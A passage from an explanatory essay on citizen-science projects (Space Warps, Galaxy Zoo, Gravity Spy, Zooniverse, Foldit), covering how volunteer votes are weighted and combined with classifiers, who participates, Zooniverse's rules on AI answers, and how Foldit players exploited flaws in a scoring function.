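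### Simulated lenses and real ones

The simulated lenses were also easier to spot than many real ones, because the team had removed any that would be hard to see. In a second *Space Warps* paper, More, Verma and colleagues (2015) tested how much this mattered by checking 59 confirmed or very promising lenses that two computer programs had already found in the same survey. Of these, 39 (66%) passed the first stage, and 34 (58%) remained after the second stage and a final check by experts.

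Most of the lenses that volunteers missed had small, faint arcs that blended into the light of the galaxy in front. One of the programs subtracted that light before searching, but volunteers saw the pictures with the light still in them. About half of the lenses on that program's list that volunteers missed were hard for anyone to see. The rest had faint blue smudges that More and colleagues thought volunteers should have noticed.

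Tests that are too easy also distort the probabilities the software calculates. Suppose volunteers spot 80% of the simulated lenses but only 30% of the faint real ones. A no should multiply the odds that a tile contains a faint lens by about 0.78, but the software multiplies them by 0.22. After six noes, it puts the probability at about one in 40 million and retires the tile. The correct figure would be about one in 23,000, which is more than a fifth of the starting probability.

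Judging by volunteers' comments, about 5% of the simulations looked unrealistic. In some, the arcs were too far from the galaxy for its apparent mass, and in others the supposed lens was a nearby spiral galaxy that was unlikely to act as one. Very bright arcs could look too smooth. A volunteer who learned to recognize these flaws could do well on the tests without getting better at finding lenses.

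The simulated arcs in the tests were mostly blue, but volunteers also picked out red ones. Three experts graded the 665 tiles that scored highest in the second stage, and the search ended with 59 new candidates, 29 of them promising. In a rerun of the first stage, More and colleagues counted only the votes that substantially shifted a tile's probability, which came mostly from people with good records. This would have raised the share of known lenses found to about 80%, but with somewhat lower purity. Sonnenfeld, Verma and colleagues later used Space Warps to search images from Hyper Suprime-Cam (*Survey of gravitationally lensed objects in HSC Imaging (SuGOHI)*, 2020).

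Good test items would be harder to make for a map of model internals, because most features have no established label. A project could test its labellers, human or machine, on well-studied features such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. But those are easy cases, like bright simulated lenses, and doing well on them might not predict much about how reliably a labeller handles obscure features.

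### Faster retirement with a classifier

Space Warps' method also works on common objects. *Integrating human and machine intelligence in galaxy morphology classification tasks* (Beck, Scarlata and colleagues, 2018) applied it to old votes from Galaxy Zoo 2, using only the first question, which asked whether a galaxy is smooth or has features. Galaxy Zoo 2 had not tested volunteers on galaxies with known answers, so 15 professional astronomers labelled 3,496 of its galaxies afterwards for this purpose. The team then replayed the votes day by day and retired a galaxy when its probability of having features rose above 0.99 or fell below 0.004.

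In 92 days of votes, this method retired 226,124 galaxies. The original project, which needed 30 votes to finish a galaxy, had finished only about 48,000 by then. The new labels matched the original majority for 95.7% of the galaxies. Half of the galaxies needed nine votes or fewer, compared with a median of 30 in a simulation where all volunteers had the same average ability. Difficult galaxies collected more votes than easy ones before they were retired.

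The team then added a random forest, a program that combines the predictions of many simple decision trees. It used measurements such as how concentrated or lopsided a galaxy's light is. Each night the program trained on the galaxies that volunteers had retired, and once it was accurate enough, it retired any others it could classify with high confidence. Volunteers continued to classify the rest. Together, the volunteers and the program retired 210,803 galaxies in 32 days, at least eight times the original rate, with about 93% agreement.

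These gains are for one question with two possible answers, and Galaxy Zoo also needs votes on the follow-up questions. "Agreement" again means agreement with the volunteers' own majority, including any mistakes they shared. Most disagreements were over galaxies whose original vote was nearly even, so neither label deserves much confidence. Beck and colleagues also found that as few as two votes from volunteers with excellent records could retire a galaxy, and that these votes were occasionally wrong. They suggest requiring a minimum number of votes as well as a probability threshold.

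Galaxy Zoo has since given more of the work to software, as in its Euclid catalogue of 2025. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Science* (2024), Fortson, Crowston and colleagues raise the concern that people will make fewer accidental discoveries if they see a smaller share of the images. Galaxy Zoo volunteers found the Green Peas, a previously unknown kind of galaxy, because they noticed something nobody had asked them to look for.

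### Training levels in Gravity Spy

Gravity Spy combined people and a classifier from its opening in October 2016. Its images come from LIGO, a pair of detectors in the United States that measure gravitational waves, ripples in space produced by events such as black hole collisions. The detectors respond to changes in length of about 10⁻¹⁸ metres, so they also pick up disturbances from their own equipment and surroundings. Short bursts of this noise, called glitches, can hide a real signal or imitate one. By spring 2020 the project had received more than 1.4 million glitches, about one per minute of observation, while the detectors had recorded about a hundred astronomical events.

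Volunteers see each glitch as a picture of its frequencies over time and sort it by shape into classes with names such as Whistle, Blip and Koi Fish. Twenty classes would overwhelm a beginner, so the project introduces the classes in levels. In the original design, described in *Gravity Spy* (2016), a neural network first classifies every glitch and gives each classification a confidence score. Beginners get glitches that the network has assigned with high confidence to one of two distinctive classes, and they can choose either class or "None of the Above". At first, 40% of their images are ones that experts have already labelled, and beginners get immediate feedback on these. This share falls as they answer correctly. Volunteers who do well move up to levels with more classes and with glitches that the network classified less confidently.

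The levels appear to work. *Gravity Spy*, a review of the project by Zevin, Jackson and colleagues (2023), reports an experiment in which one group of newcomers went through the levels while another got all the classes at once without training. The first group was more accurate and contributed significantly more classifications. Accuracy was judged partly by agreement with the eventual consensus, which can be wrong, but the first group also agreed more often with the experts' labels.

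For weighting votes, the original design extended Space Warps' two-by-two table to a row and a column for every class, since a volunteer might recognize Whistles reliably but confuse two other classes. The software would convert the votes on a glitch into a probability for each class and average it with the network's:

combined score = ½ × (probability from volunteers + probability from network)

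If the network gave Whistle 0.9 and the volunteers' votes gave it 0.2, the combined score would be 0.55. If the retirement threshold were higher than that, more people would see the glitch, or it would move to a higher level. Glitches that passed the threshold would join the network's training set. This way, volunteers could correct the network, and its scores could reduce the number of votes needed for easy glitches.

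### A classifier that was confidently wrong

The project put only part of this design into practice. It combines volunteers' records with the network's score when it decides whether to retire a glitch. But Zevin and colleagues explain that they never introduced a fuller Bayesian model, which would have estimated each volunteer's ability and each glitch's class together. A simulation suggested that this model would need fewer votes, but the network sometimes gave high confidence to the wrong class. A volunteer who classified such a glitch correctly would have lost credit and found it harder to move up.

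For the same reason, the team abandoned a plan to use the network's confident labels as known-answer items. Promotion still depends on glitches that experts have labelled. A project that asked people to check machine-written feature labels would have the same problem if it scored people by their agreement with the machine, because it would penalize those who found the machine's mistakes.

The most recent version of the network described in the review scored 99.8% on validation data covering only the 23 classes it had learned. Some of the labels used for that score were probably wrong, because they came from earlier networks and volunteers. When LIGO's fourth observing run began in 2023, the detectors produced a new kind of glitch, and the network classified it as a Whistle with high confidence. Volunteers noticed first, and the scientists soon after. Whistle was one of the two classes in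 the beginners' level, where people depend most on the network to choose suitable examples.

Retraining also took longer than planned. The network was meant to retrain whenever volunteers finished another 100 glitches, but the team had not fully automated this by 2023. Volunteers' labels contained errors, and rare classes had few examples. Several versions of the network were in use, so the team had to track which data each one had been trained on. Detector scientists needed classifications almost immediately, so they came to rely on the network instead of waiting for volunteers' answers, which were in theory better. The project therefore began to retire glitches sooner and to give volunteers a larger role in finding new classes.

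### New kinds of noise

Volunteers can add new classes of glitch, which a network trained on a fixed list can't do. During trials in 2016, before the public launch, they identified two and named them Paired Doves and Helix. Paired Doves were especially important because they resemble the signal from two merging objects, so an astronomer could mistake one for a discovery. Volunteers found two more classes, 1080 Line and 1400 Ripple, in data from the second observing run.

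Proposals for new glitch classes usually start with glitches labelled "None of the Above". A volunteer who notices several similar glitches gathers them into a collection and can use a search tool to find more in the full dataset. The volunteer then submits a proposal with a name, a description, one reference example and the collection, and a LIGO member decides whether the class is real and useful. Volunteers had drafted more than 30 proposals by the time of the review.

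The best evidence for the volunteers' judgement is a class of glitches that they and LIGO scientists found independently. The volunteers called it Crown, and the scientists called it Fast Scattering. Networks trained on either group's examples gave comparable results. The class was connected with ground motion and accounted for a large share of the glitches at LIGO's Livingston detector during the third observing run.

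The project can use only as many such discoveries as its experts have time to review. A reviewer has to check that a proposed class exists in the data and still affects the detectors, and explain any rejection to the volunteer. As a result, some proposals waited many months. The team trained students to review them, but the students became busy or moved on. Some volunteers who moderate the discussion boards know as much about the detectors as the students, but they lack formal training and access to LIGO's password-protected resources.

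## Zooniverse: who does the work, why, and the rule against AI answers

Few volunteers become as involved as Gravity Spy's moderators. Most people who try a Zooniverse project never come back to it. The platform reached a billion classifications in June 2026, an average of about 330 for each of its three million volunteers, but hardly any of them have done close to that number.

### A small share of volunteers does most of the work

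In *Crowd science user contribution patterns and their implications*, Sauermann and Franzoni (2015) examined the first 180 days of all seven projects that Zooniverse started in 2010. These included Planet Hunters, a search for planets around other stars, and Old Weather, in which volunteers copied out old ships' logbooks. Across the seven projects, 100,386 participants contributed 129,540 hours, an average of about 77 minutes each.

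On average, the most active tenth of a project's volunteers made 79% of its classifications, with a range of 71% to 88% across projects. Volunteers in that tenth therefore averaged roughly 34 times as many classifications as the rest. The 73% of participants who took part on only one day made 15% of the classifications.

The Gini coefficient measures this kind of inequality, from 0 if everyone contributes equally to 1 if one person does everything. The seven projects averaged 0.85. Earlier studies found 0.75 to 0.79 for open-source software and at least 0.92 for Wikipedia.

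The busiest volunteers did more mainly because they spent more time. In six of the seven projects they were also faster, by 14% on average. They were typically no faster than others on their first day, so Sauermann and Franzoni think they learned with practice. The study measured time and output but not accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the busiest volunteers also gave better answers.

In a project of average size, then, some 1,400 people did nearly four fifths of the work. This matters more for the catalogue as a whole than for any single galaxy, as long as each vote on a galaxy comes from a different person. A volunteer who calls every faint disk smooth will do little harm by classifying ten galaxies, but may shift the vote on thousands by classifying ten thousand. An astronomer could check for this by leaving out the busiest volunteers' classifications and seeing whether the result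 changes. Regulars do help with quality control, because they classify enough items with known answers for a system like Space Warps' to estimate their skill.

Projects also can't count on volunteers to work steadily. Activity was highest at launch and then declined, with spikes after emails from organizers or press coverage, such as a *Time* magazine article about Planet Hunters. Sauermann and Franzoni conclude that crowds are better suited to archives than to streams of data that need constant attention. Gravity Spy ran into this problem because its detector scientists could not wait for volunteers.

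### Why people take part

*Galaxy Zoo: Motivations of Citizen Scientists* (Raddick, Bracey and colleagues, 2013) reports the largest survey of motives. Between November 2008 and March 2009, the researchers asked Galaxy Zoo volunteers to rate twelve motives drawn from earlier interviews and then pick the most important one. Of the 10,532 people who picked one, 39.8% chose "I am excited to contribute to original scientific research". Next came interest in astronomy (12.4%), the chance to see galaxies that few people had seen before (10.4%) and the beauty of the images (8.9%). Only 2.8% chose fun, 1.6% chose learning, and 16 people chose meeting others with similar interests.

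Contributing to research came out clearly ahead only when volunteers had to choose among the motives; when they rated each one separately, it did not get the highest score. Only about 6% of registered volunteers answered the newsletter that carried the survey, and the reward for answering, early access to Galaxy Zoo 2, would appeal most to people who were already keen. The survey is therefore better evidence about committed volunteers than about the majority who look at a few galaxies and leave.

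Respondents could also describe other motives in their own words, and three raters sorted these descriptions into categories. For one question, all three agreed on only 28% of 1,645 answers, even though they had drawn up the categories together. A project that collects free-text feature labels would have the same difficulty.

If people mainly want to contribute to research, a project can reward them by showing that it has used their work. The University of Minnesota counts more than 600 peer-reviewed publications that used work by Zooniverse volunteers. NASA has sponsored 31 projects on the platform. It lists 96 publications from those projects, 56 of which name volunteers as co-authors.

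### Who takes part and what they look at

Data from volunteers can be biased by who the volunteers are or by which items they choose to work on. These two biases need different remedies.

Galaxy Zoo's volunteers were far from representative of the public. In Raddick and colleagues' survey, 82% were men, and two thirds lived in the United States or Britain. Among American respondents aged 25 or over, 69% had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with about 35% of American internet users of that age.

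Allf, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Citizen Science as an Ecosystem of Engagement*, found a similarly narrow group outside Zooniverse. They surveyed participants in the Christmas Bird Count, in a North Carolina camera-trap project called Candid Critters, and in projects listed on SciStarter, an online catalogue. About 5% of respondents belonged to an ethnic or racial minority, compared with 40% of the US population, and about half had an advanced degree, compared with 12%. More than four fifths of the responses came from bird counters, so these figures mostly describe them. SciStarter's users were somewhat more varied, with 12% from minorities and 69% women. Who takes part evidently depends on a project's subject and where it recruits.

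Allf and colleagues also found that 77% of the people they studied had joined more than one project. Adding up the participants of several projects therefore counts many people more than once, and two projects that seem to confirm each other may share volunteers.

An unrepresentative crowd distorts the data only if the missing people would have answered differently, and neither survey tested that. Americans and Brazilians have no obvious reason to disagree about whether a galaxy has spiral arms, but differences are easier to imagine with feature labels. A labeller who doesn't follow cricket might label a feature "sport" when it responds only to bowling figures, and twenty others who don't follow it might agree. The remedy is to recruit people with other knowledge.

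Some projects attract far more volunteers than others on the same platform. In their first 180 days, Planet Hunters drew 28,828 people, who contributed more than 54,000 hours, while Galaxy Zoo Supernovae drew 3,186 people, who contributed about 1,890 hours. Sauermann told Georgia Tech, where he then worked, that people asked to help with science that seems boring "may just prefer to watch television". Publicity also matters. In *Exploring Project Connections Across the Citizen Science Landscape*, Futch, Larson and colleagues (2024) found that the most popular projects on SciStarter were the ones the site featured or promoted by email, although the site may have chosen some of them because they were already popular.

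Within a project, organizers can solve this problem by assigning items to volunteers, as Galaxy Zoo did when it showed each visitor a random galaxy. A map of model internals that lets people browse and label whatever they like would still have the problem. Visitors would probably go first to features that look sinister or funny, and an auditor could not tell whether a feature lacked a good label because it was hard to describe or because it was dull.

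### Messages to people about to leave

Since most volunteers leave quickly, even a small increase in how much each one does could produce a lot of data. Segal, Gal and colleagues tested this on Galaxy Zoo in August and September 2015, in *Intervention Strategies for Increasing Engagement in Crowdsourcing*. They trained a program on past records to predict whether a volunteer would stop within the next five minutes, using measures such as how long the volunteer usually stayed and how quickly they were answering.

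The team wrote three messages. One thanked volunteers and began "Please don't stop just yet." Another invited them to the discussion boards, and the third told them not to worry about being right. Each message went to two groups. In one, volunteers saw it when the program predicted that they were about to leave, and in the other they saw it at a random time. A seventh group saw no message. Each group had about 570 people, although the paper gives a total smaller than the sum of the groups.

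Only the message of thanks shown at the predicted moment had a clear effect. Volunteers who saw it then made 19.6% more classifications than those who saw the same message at random times. Surprisingly, they worked faster rather than staying longer, averaging 26 seconds per galaxy after the message, compared with 33.5 seconds in the group without messages.

Faster answers might be less accurate. Segal and colleagues had no galaxies with known answers, so they compared each group's votes with all the votes Galaxy Zoo had collected since 2012, and found no significant difference between the groups. This makes careless clicking less likely, but doesn't rule out shared mistakes. One significant result among several comparisons could also be luck, but a second trial makes that less plausible. In that trial, three groups with different levels of predicted risk received the message of thanks, and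 all three did more than a group that didn't receive it.

The team left out 33 exceptionally active people, who averaged 456 classifications per session, because they needed no encouragement. The experiment therefore shows how to get more from casual volunteers but provides little evidence about the people who do most of the work.

In a follow-up, *Optimizing Interventions via Offline Policy Evaluation* (2018), Segal, Gal and colleagues let a program choose which of the three messages to send as well as when to send it. They report 69% more contributions than with the earlier method. This figure is less convincing because they counted people in the new group only if they had seen at least one of the two messages that the earlier method did not use. Each person could see at most one message per session, so people who came back often had more chances to qualify. Part of the 69% may therefore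 come from counting more active volunteers in the new group.

The experiment also damaged some volunteers' trust. According to Galaxy Zoo's *Messaging Test*, a note to participants afterwards, the team had told volunteers that it was testing a new messaging system, but not that it was measuring the effect on their behaviour, because telling them would have changed the results. When Galaxy Zoo (2018) published the findings, almost three years after the first trial, one volunteer asked why it had taken so long to tell the "lab rats". Another complained that the project was now modifying its volunteers' behaviour as well as its images. Zooniverse (2018) then explained how it would seek ethics approval for such studies, a process that depends on the institution in charge.

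The complaint about images referred to an older dispute. In January 2011 the Galaxy Zoo team added simulated active nuclei, the bright centres of some galaxies, to real pictures to see whether they skewed the votes. *When Scientists Become Social Scientists* (2018) describes how a short blog post called the images "fake" and some volunteers objected that legitimate science should not involve simulated data. A trusted volunteer moderator did much to calm the discussion, and the team changed how it announced such tests. Space Warps shows that volunteers will accept test items if they know about them. But projects that need such items also need their volunteers' consent, which a careless announcement can lose.

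### How Zooniverse wrote its rules on AI

Zooniverse projects began using machine learning about 15 years ago, and roughly a third now use it. Drahl reports in *Relaying Public Input on Machine Learning to Researchers* that volunteers became noticeably more uneasy about it from late 2023. By then, chatbots had become widely known and more humanities projects had begun using volunteers' answers to train models. Some volunteers were mildly concerned, while others could not believe Zooniverse allowed it.

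Zooniverse responded with four online workshops for volunteers, project leaders and outside experts in the second half of 2025. Before each one, it sent a survey to its whole email list. In *A New AI Ethics Framework for Zooniverse*, Burgess and Blickhan (2026) report more than 1,000 responses to the first survey, 1,400 to the second and 1,300 to the third, but only 635 to the last, which concerned the later use of volunteers' data. Even 1,400 people are fewer than one in 2,000 registered volunteers, and they chose to answer, so Burgess and Blickhan present the surveys as a way to set the agenda rather than as research into volunteers' opinions. Respondents worried most that AI would harm data quality.

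The resulting framework appeared on 9 September 2026. It recommends that every team using AI or machine learning be ready to explain who is responsible for data quality, what techniques the project uses, when and where in the process it uses them, and why, including who benefits and what the research would look like without AI. Zooniverse expects teams to disclose any use of AI on the project's home page so that volunteers can decide whether to take part. It has also added the recommendations to its review of new projects. Its guidance for research teams does not require existing projects to update their pages, so volunteers can't yet assume that a project without a notice uses no AI.

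In one recommendation, Zooniverse warns that leaving the easy items to software and the rest to people may narrow the range of people who can take part, unless the project trains newcomers for the harder work. Judging by the participation figures, it could also reduce the number of regular volunteers. People who return do about 85% of the work, but they all started as beginners, and beginners who see only images that a neural network couldn't classify may not come back.

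Zooniverse also advises teams to link to the whole document when volunteers see only a fragment, such as one word of a machine's transcription. The same advice applies to checking machine-written feature labels, because a reviewer who sees only the few excerpts the machine was given may approve a label that fits those excerpts and nothing else.

### A ban that relies on honesty

Zooniverse tells volunteers not to use generative AI tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini for classification unless a project explicitly allows it, because researchers come to the platform for human judgement. Research teams may use generative AI to write or translate a project's pages, provided they disclose it and take responsibility for any errors.

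Most survey respondents thought volunteers should never use AI for their tasks or should use it only for very specific ones, and very few said they had used it. This is mildly reassuring, but people who break a rule are less likely to answer a survey about it, or to answer truthfully. If only one volunteer in a hundred used a chatbot, but each was as active as the average member of the busiest tenth, they would still supply about 8% of all answers.

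The framework includes no method for detecting AI answers and no penalty for giving them, so the rule depends mainly on volunteers having little reason to break it. People who are paid per task can earn more per hour by handing the work to a chatbot. Unpaid volunteers who want to contribute to research gain nothing by doing this, and those who enjoy looking at galaxies would miss out on it. This protection is weaker when a project offers other rewards. Some of Raddick and colleagues' respondents mentioned school assignments as a reason to take part, and a student who has to submit a set number of classifications by a deadline has a motive to cheat.

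The usual quality checks aren't enough to enforce the rule against AI answers. Known-answer items catch bad answers whether they come from a person or an AI, but a chatbot that recognizes lenses well would pass Space Warps' tests and gain weight in the vote. Zooniverse can record the time between answers, so software could look for people who answer implausibly fast or at perfectly regular intervals. That might expose a script, but not a person who copies each answer from a chatbot by hand.

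Undetected AI answers do the most damage when several volunteers use the same model, because their votes are then no longer independent. In the Space Warps example, six yeses from fairly good volunteers raised the probability of a lens from 0.0002 to 0.98. If all six had copied the same answer from one chatbot with the same hit and false-alarm rates as the volunteers, their votes should count as only one yes. The correct probability would then be 0.0016, but the software would still calculate 0.98.

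Written answers are especially easy to copy from a chatbot. A volunteer labelling features could paste in the example texts and submit the chatbot's description. The site would record a person as the label's author, and a researcher who used such labels to judge machine-written ones would be comparing one model's output with another's.

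## Foldit: competing on a score that can mislead

Foldit's volunteers build models of proteins instead of answering questions about pictures, so the project can't check their work by counting votes. Software scores every model, and players compete for the highest score. A mistake doesn't raise a model's score just because it is popular. But the scoring formula has errors, and these become a shared bias because anyone who wants to win has to build the models it overrates.

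### How the game works

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. Their order determines the shape the chain folds into, which is normally the one with the lowest energy. Foldit estimates this energy with a program called Rosetta, which adds up terms for effects such as atoms being too close together, electrical attraction and hydrogen bonds. Foldit then multiplies the total by a negative number, so the lowest energy gets the highest score.

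The idea for Foldit came from volunteers on an earlier project, Rosetta@home, who lent their idle computers for folding calculations and could watch the progress on a screensaver. In the interview *Protein designer David Baker*, Baker recalls that some of them wrote to say they could do better themselves. His laboratory at the University of Washington and the university's Center for Game Science released Foldit in 2008. Players pull on the protein chain with a mouse or run small optimization programs, and the score changes as they work. A puzzle typically stays open for a week.

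Foldit became famous in 2011, when players predicted the structure of a protease, a protein-cutting enzyme, from the Mason-Pfizer monkey virus. Crystallographers had been trying to solve the structure for more than a decade, and the players' model was accurate enough for them to solve it from the X-ray data, as Koepnick (2019) recounts in the doctoral thesis *Protein design by citizen scientists*. The data were also an independent test of the model, because Foldit's score had not used them.

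### Why low energy is not enough for design

In a prediction puzzle like this one, players know the order of the amino acids and look for the shape. The score is a fairly good guide, because a natural protein usually folds into one shape. Koepnick explains that when predictions fail, it is usually because the search never reached the right shape, rather than because the software miscalculated that shape's energy.

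Design puzzles are harder because players choose both the shape and the amino acids. A chain can have very low energy in the intended shape and almost equally low energy in others, in which case it may never settle. A designer therefore needs a large gap:

gap = energy of the best alternative shape − energy of the designed shape

Suppose design A has an energy of −200 in its intended shape and −198 in its best alternative, while design B has −180 and −150. A wins the puzzle by 20 units, but B is much more likely to fold as intended, because its intended shape is 30 units below its best alternative and A's is only 2 below. Foldit can't simply score this gap, because even a small protein has far too many alternative shapes to check.

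### Designs that exploited the score

Koepnick, Flatten and colleagues (2019), in *De novo protein design by citizen scientists*, describe what happened when players tried to design proteins from scratch. Each puzzle began with a straight chain of 60 to 100 copies of one amino acid. Players had seven days to fold it and choose a new sequence. They soon found high-scoring designs that no trained protein designer would have made, and the researchers added rules to prevent them:

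| Top-scoring designs | Why they would probably fail | Rule added |
|---|---|---|
| A long coil, or helix, made entirely of water-loving amino acids | Without a core that avoids water, little holds the chain in one shape | A minimum share of amino acids, such as 30%, must be buried |
| A core full of alanine and glycine, the two smallest amino acids | Small parts can slide past each other instead of interlocking | No alanine or glycine in helices or sheets |
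| Large amino acids in loose contact with their neighbours | They may form stronger contacts in some other shape | A penalty for large amino acids with weak contacts |

Sheets, in the second rule, are the other common local structure in proteins, made of strands lying side by side.

These rules are cruder than the science behind them. Natural helices often contain alanine, for example, so the second rule excludes some good proteins. But the rule is quick to check, and Foldit has to rescore a model up to 30 times a second while a player moves it. Koepnick also used Rosetta's energy alone to compare top designs from before and after the changes. The new designs looked much more like real proteins, but their energy was significantly higher, which made them worse by the original standard.

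None of the three problems would surprise a structural biologist. Professional designers had used Rosetta for years without noticing that it allowed these problems, because they had never tried shapes that had them.

With the rules in place, players settled on bundles of three or four helices. They had found that designs with sheets scored lower, so competitive players had stopped making them. Koepnick and Haydon write in *Protein design by citizen scientists* (2019), a blog post with the same title as the thesis, that players grew bored but had to keep making helical bundles to stay competitive. The researchers then limited helices to half of a design's amino acids.

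Players responded with a variety of mixed designs that looked as good as experts' work, but nearly all of those tested in the laboratory failed. The team announced the first tests of mixed designs in February 2015 and posted no further update on them for two years. The designs failed because players had bent the protein's backbone into strained positions that are rare in nature, and Rosetta underestimated the energy this takes. Professionals had missed the error because they usually built their designs from pieces of natural proteins. According to Koepnick and Haydon, players gave the team its first clue when they noticed a discrepancy in the design tools.

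The team made Rosetta's penalties for strain steeper, restricted players to 19 unstrained kinds of turn, and added tools for building better backbones. The corrected penalties are now part of Rosetta, so scientists who never play Foldit benefit too.

### The laboratory as judge

Before testing a design in the laboratory, the researchers used Rosetta@home to predict its shape from its sequence. They rejected the design if the program found another shape with similar or lower energy, or couldn't find the intended one. This partly checked the energy gap between the intended shape and its alternatives, which Foldit's score leaves out. For the designs that passed, they ordered synthetic genes, had bacteria produce the proteins and purified them. They then tested whether the proteins stayed separate in solution and contained the expected helices and sheets.

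| Designs | Tested | Well folded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helical bundles, after the first rules | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| Mixed designs, before the backbone changes | 37 | 4 | 11% |
| Mixed designs, after the backbone changes | 97 | 46 | 47% |
| All | 146 | 56 | 38% |

The improvement in mixed designs from 11% to 47% is too large to be luck. But the team made several changes at once, and players had more practice by then, so we can't tell from the figures how much each change contributed.

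The 38% success rate covers only the 146 designs, which had already passed the check on Rosetta@home. Players produced over ten million models, according to the review *Recent advances in de novo protein design*, and the rate doesn't show how many of those would fold. Experts choosing by eye contributed little to the success, because for 96 of the 146 designs the team took top-ranked models without inspecting them first.

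"Well folded" is also a fairly loose standard, because a protein can contain the right amounts of helix and sheet and still arrange them differently from the design. The team determined detailed structures for only four proteins, three with X-rays and one with nuclear magnetic resonance. In all four, the backbone was close to the player's model, with typical deviations between 0.9 and 1.7 ångströms. For comparison, a bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 ångströms long. The other 52 probably resemble their designs too, but the evidence for their exact shapes is weaker.

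The successful designs covered 20 different folds, or overall arrangements, including one that nobody had seen in a natural protein. Thirty-two of the proteins stayed fully folded at 95°C.

### Better geometry without a better fit

More recently, Foldit players have tried to repair published structures. The Protein Data Bank, the main public archive of protein structures, does not require peer review of the models it receives, and many contain errors. A project called PDB-REDO automatically recalculates models based on X-ray data, but it only modestly improves some of the worst ones.

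In *Reconstructing biological molecules with help from video gamers* (2025), Petrides, Joosten and colleagues tested whether players could give PDB-REDO a better starting point. They chose 58 structures, mostly for their poor geometry, such as colliding atoms and strained backbones. Players received a model and a map of electron density, which shows roughly where the atoms should be. The players' score combined Rosetta's energy with the fit to this map. The puzzles attracted an average of about 80,000 solutions each.

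A script reduced these to about 100 high-scoring solutions that differed from one another, and PDB-REDO refined each one. A program then discarded models with abnormal bonds or signs of overfitting, which means matching the errors in the data as well as the real pattern. It chose the remaining model with the lowest R-free.

R-free is a held-out measure, a check of quality that contributors were not optimising for. An X-ray experiment records thousands of spots, called reflections, whose strengths depend on where the atoms are. The usual measure of fit is

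R = sum of |measured strength − strength calculated from the model| ÷ sum of measured strengths

where strength means the amplitude of the X-ray wave behind a spot. A lower R means a better fit. Refinement adjusts the atoms to lower R, so R may fall simply because of overfitting. Crystallographers therefore keep a small random set of reflections out of refinement and calculate R for those separately. The result is R-free.

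Finally, Petrides and colleagues ran the complete PDB-REDO procedure twice for each protein, once from the archive's model and once from the winning Foldit model. Starting from the Foldit model improved the overall geometry in 43 of the 58 cases and made it worse in 13. But R-free showed no clear trend, and was worse in 29 cases, or half. Only eight of the changes in R-free were large enough to count as significant, four for the better and four for the worse.

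The lack of improvement is more striking because the selection procedure favoured the players. Each winning Foldit model was chosen partly for its low R-free from up to 100 candidates, while the archive supplied only one model. The geometry results, by contrast, come from measures that overlap with Foldit's score. Rosetta penalizes colliding atoms and strained backbones, so players who compete on its energy score should also do well on separate measures of the same problems.

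Better geometry is still useful because, if two models fit the data equally well, the one that breaks fewer rules of chemistry is more likely to be right, especially where the map is blurred. In the new model of one yeast protein, an amino acid is 3.2 ångströms from its previous position. Related proteins in many species have the same amino acid there, so its position could matter to a biologist studying mutations. But the study doesn't establish that players brought the models closer to the X-ray measurements overall.

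Players have noticed the conflict. In *Office Hours*, a chat posted by staff member agcohn821, one player asked why the highest-scoring models sometimes had part of a protein in a different place from where the map clearly showed it. A scientist on the project confirmed that this can happen.

However, players can improve both measures at once. In *Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework*, Horowitz, Koepnick and colleagues (2016) held a contest between crystallographers, students, Foldit players and automatic programs. A Foldit team built the most accurate structure, which fit the data better and had fewer geometric oddities than the crystallographers' model. The contest covered only one protein, so the 58 puzzles are better evidence of what usually happens.

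### Choosing when to use a player's model

PDB-REDO now checks automatically whether a player's model exists for a structure. To avoid replacing a good model with one that fits worse, Petrides and colleagues added a selection step. The software briefly refines both models and uses the Foldit one unless the archive's model is better on two counts. Its likelihood on the held-out reflections must be higher by a margin that statisticians call decisive, and its R-free must be lower by at least one standard deviation, estimated as

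σ = R-free ÷ √(number of held-out reflections)

With an R-free of 0.25 and 1,000 held-out reflections, σ is about 0.008, so the archive's model would need an R-free of about 0.242 or less to replace the Foldit model. The rule is meant to allow a slightly worse fit in return for much better geometry.

The step chose the Foldit model for 42 of the 58 proteins, with these results:

| Compared with starting from the archive's model | Always using the Foldit model | With the selection step |
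|---|---|---|
| Worse R-free | 29 | 21 |
| Better overall geometry | 43 | 33 |
| Worse overall geometry | 13 | 10 |

The selection step therefore prevented eight cases of worse fit but gave up ten improvements in geometry. Judged by these counts alone, it wasn't very selective, because half of the Foldit models had made R-free worse and rejecting 16 at random would also have removed about eight of those. It may still have caught the most serious cases, as its strict conditions were meant to do.

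A project that scores feature labels, as Neuronpedia's early game did, needs a held-out measure too. If labellers know which excerpts or model the project will use to score their work, an auditor should also check how the labels perform on a test the labellers weren't trying to pass.

### Points, teams and credit

Foldit's competition can reward very small differences in score. In Foldit's *1678* (2019), a design puzzle, the best team scored 14,865 and received 100 ranking points, while the second team scored 14,788, about half a percent less, and received 68. Yet bkoep's *The AlphaFold prediction tool in Foldit*, written by a staff member two years later, says that once a design has a reasonable score, raising it further is unlikely to make the protein better. Players competing for rank may therefore spend much of their effort on differences that don't matter to the science.

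Foldit partly compensates by letting players send scientists up to five designs other than their best-scoring ones. Five of the 56 successful proteins in the 2019 study were tested in the laboratory because players had marked them as personal favourites.

The game also ranks players individually and in teams. Some team members specialize, with one building the first rough shape and another refining it. Of the 56 successful designs, 19 were joint work. Five players contributed to the protein they named Foldit1. They often went back to earlier versions to try another path, so its history has 17 branching points, compared with two in a typical automatic design procedure.

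Players can also write scripts that automate a sequence of moves, sharing some with everyone and others only with their team. In a few of the PDB-REDO puzzles, scripts and automatic tools produced the winning model without manual adjustment, so a good script can spread one player's skill to many others. But competition also limits openness. Koepnick and colleagues say they do not publish the source code of Foldit's interface because the project depends on fair competition.

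The 56 successes came from 36 players, one of whom made ten. Few had relevant training. Koepnick surveyed every design-puzzle participant who still accepted email. Of the 324 who replied, 43% had learned most of what they knew about proteins from Foldit.

Credit is another reward, and it suits people who want to contribute to research. The 2019 study names five players among its authors and lists "Foldit Players" as a group author. PDB-REDO records in its data whether an entry uses a Foldit model, so other scientists can see where the model came from. It also displays the player's name if the player agrees.

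Incomplete credit can cause resentment. When the PDB-REDO study appeared in October 2025, players on Foldit's forum asked why its supplement named only 16 of them. A staff member replied that the list covered people whose work had led to an improved entry, apologized, and promised in future to consider everyone who contributed to a puzzle series when giving credit. The narrower rule left out the many players whose solutions came second, though the competition depended on them too.

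### Drug design with a changing score

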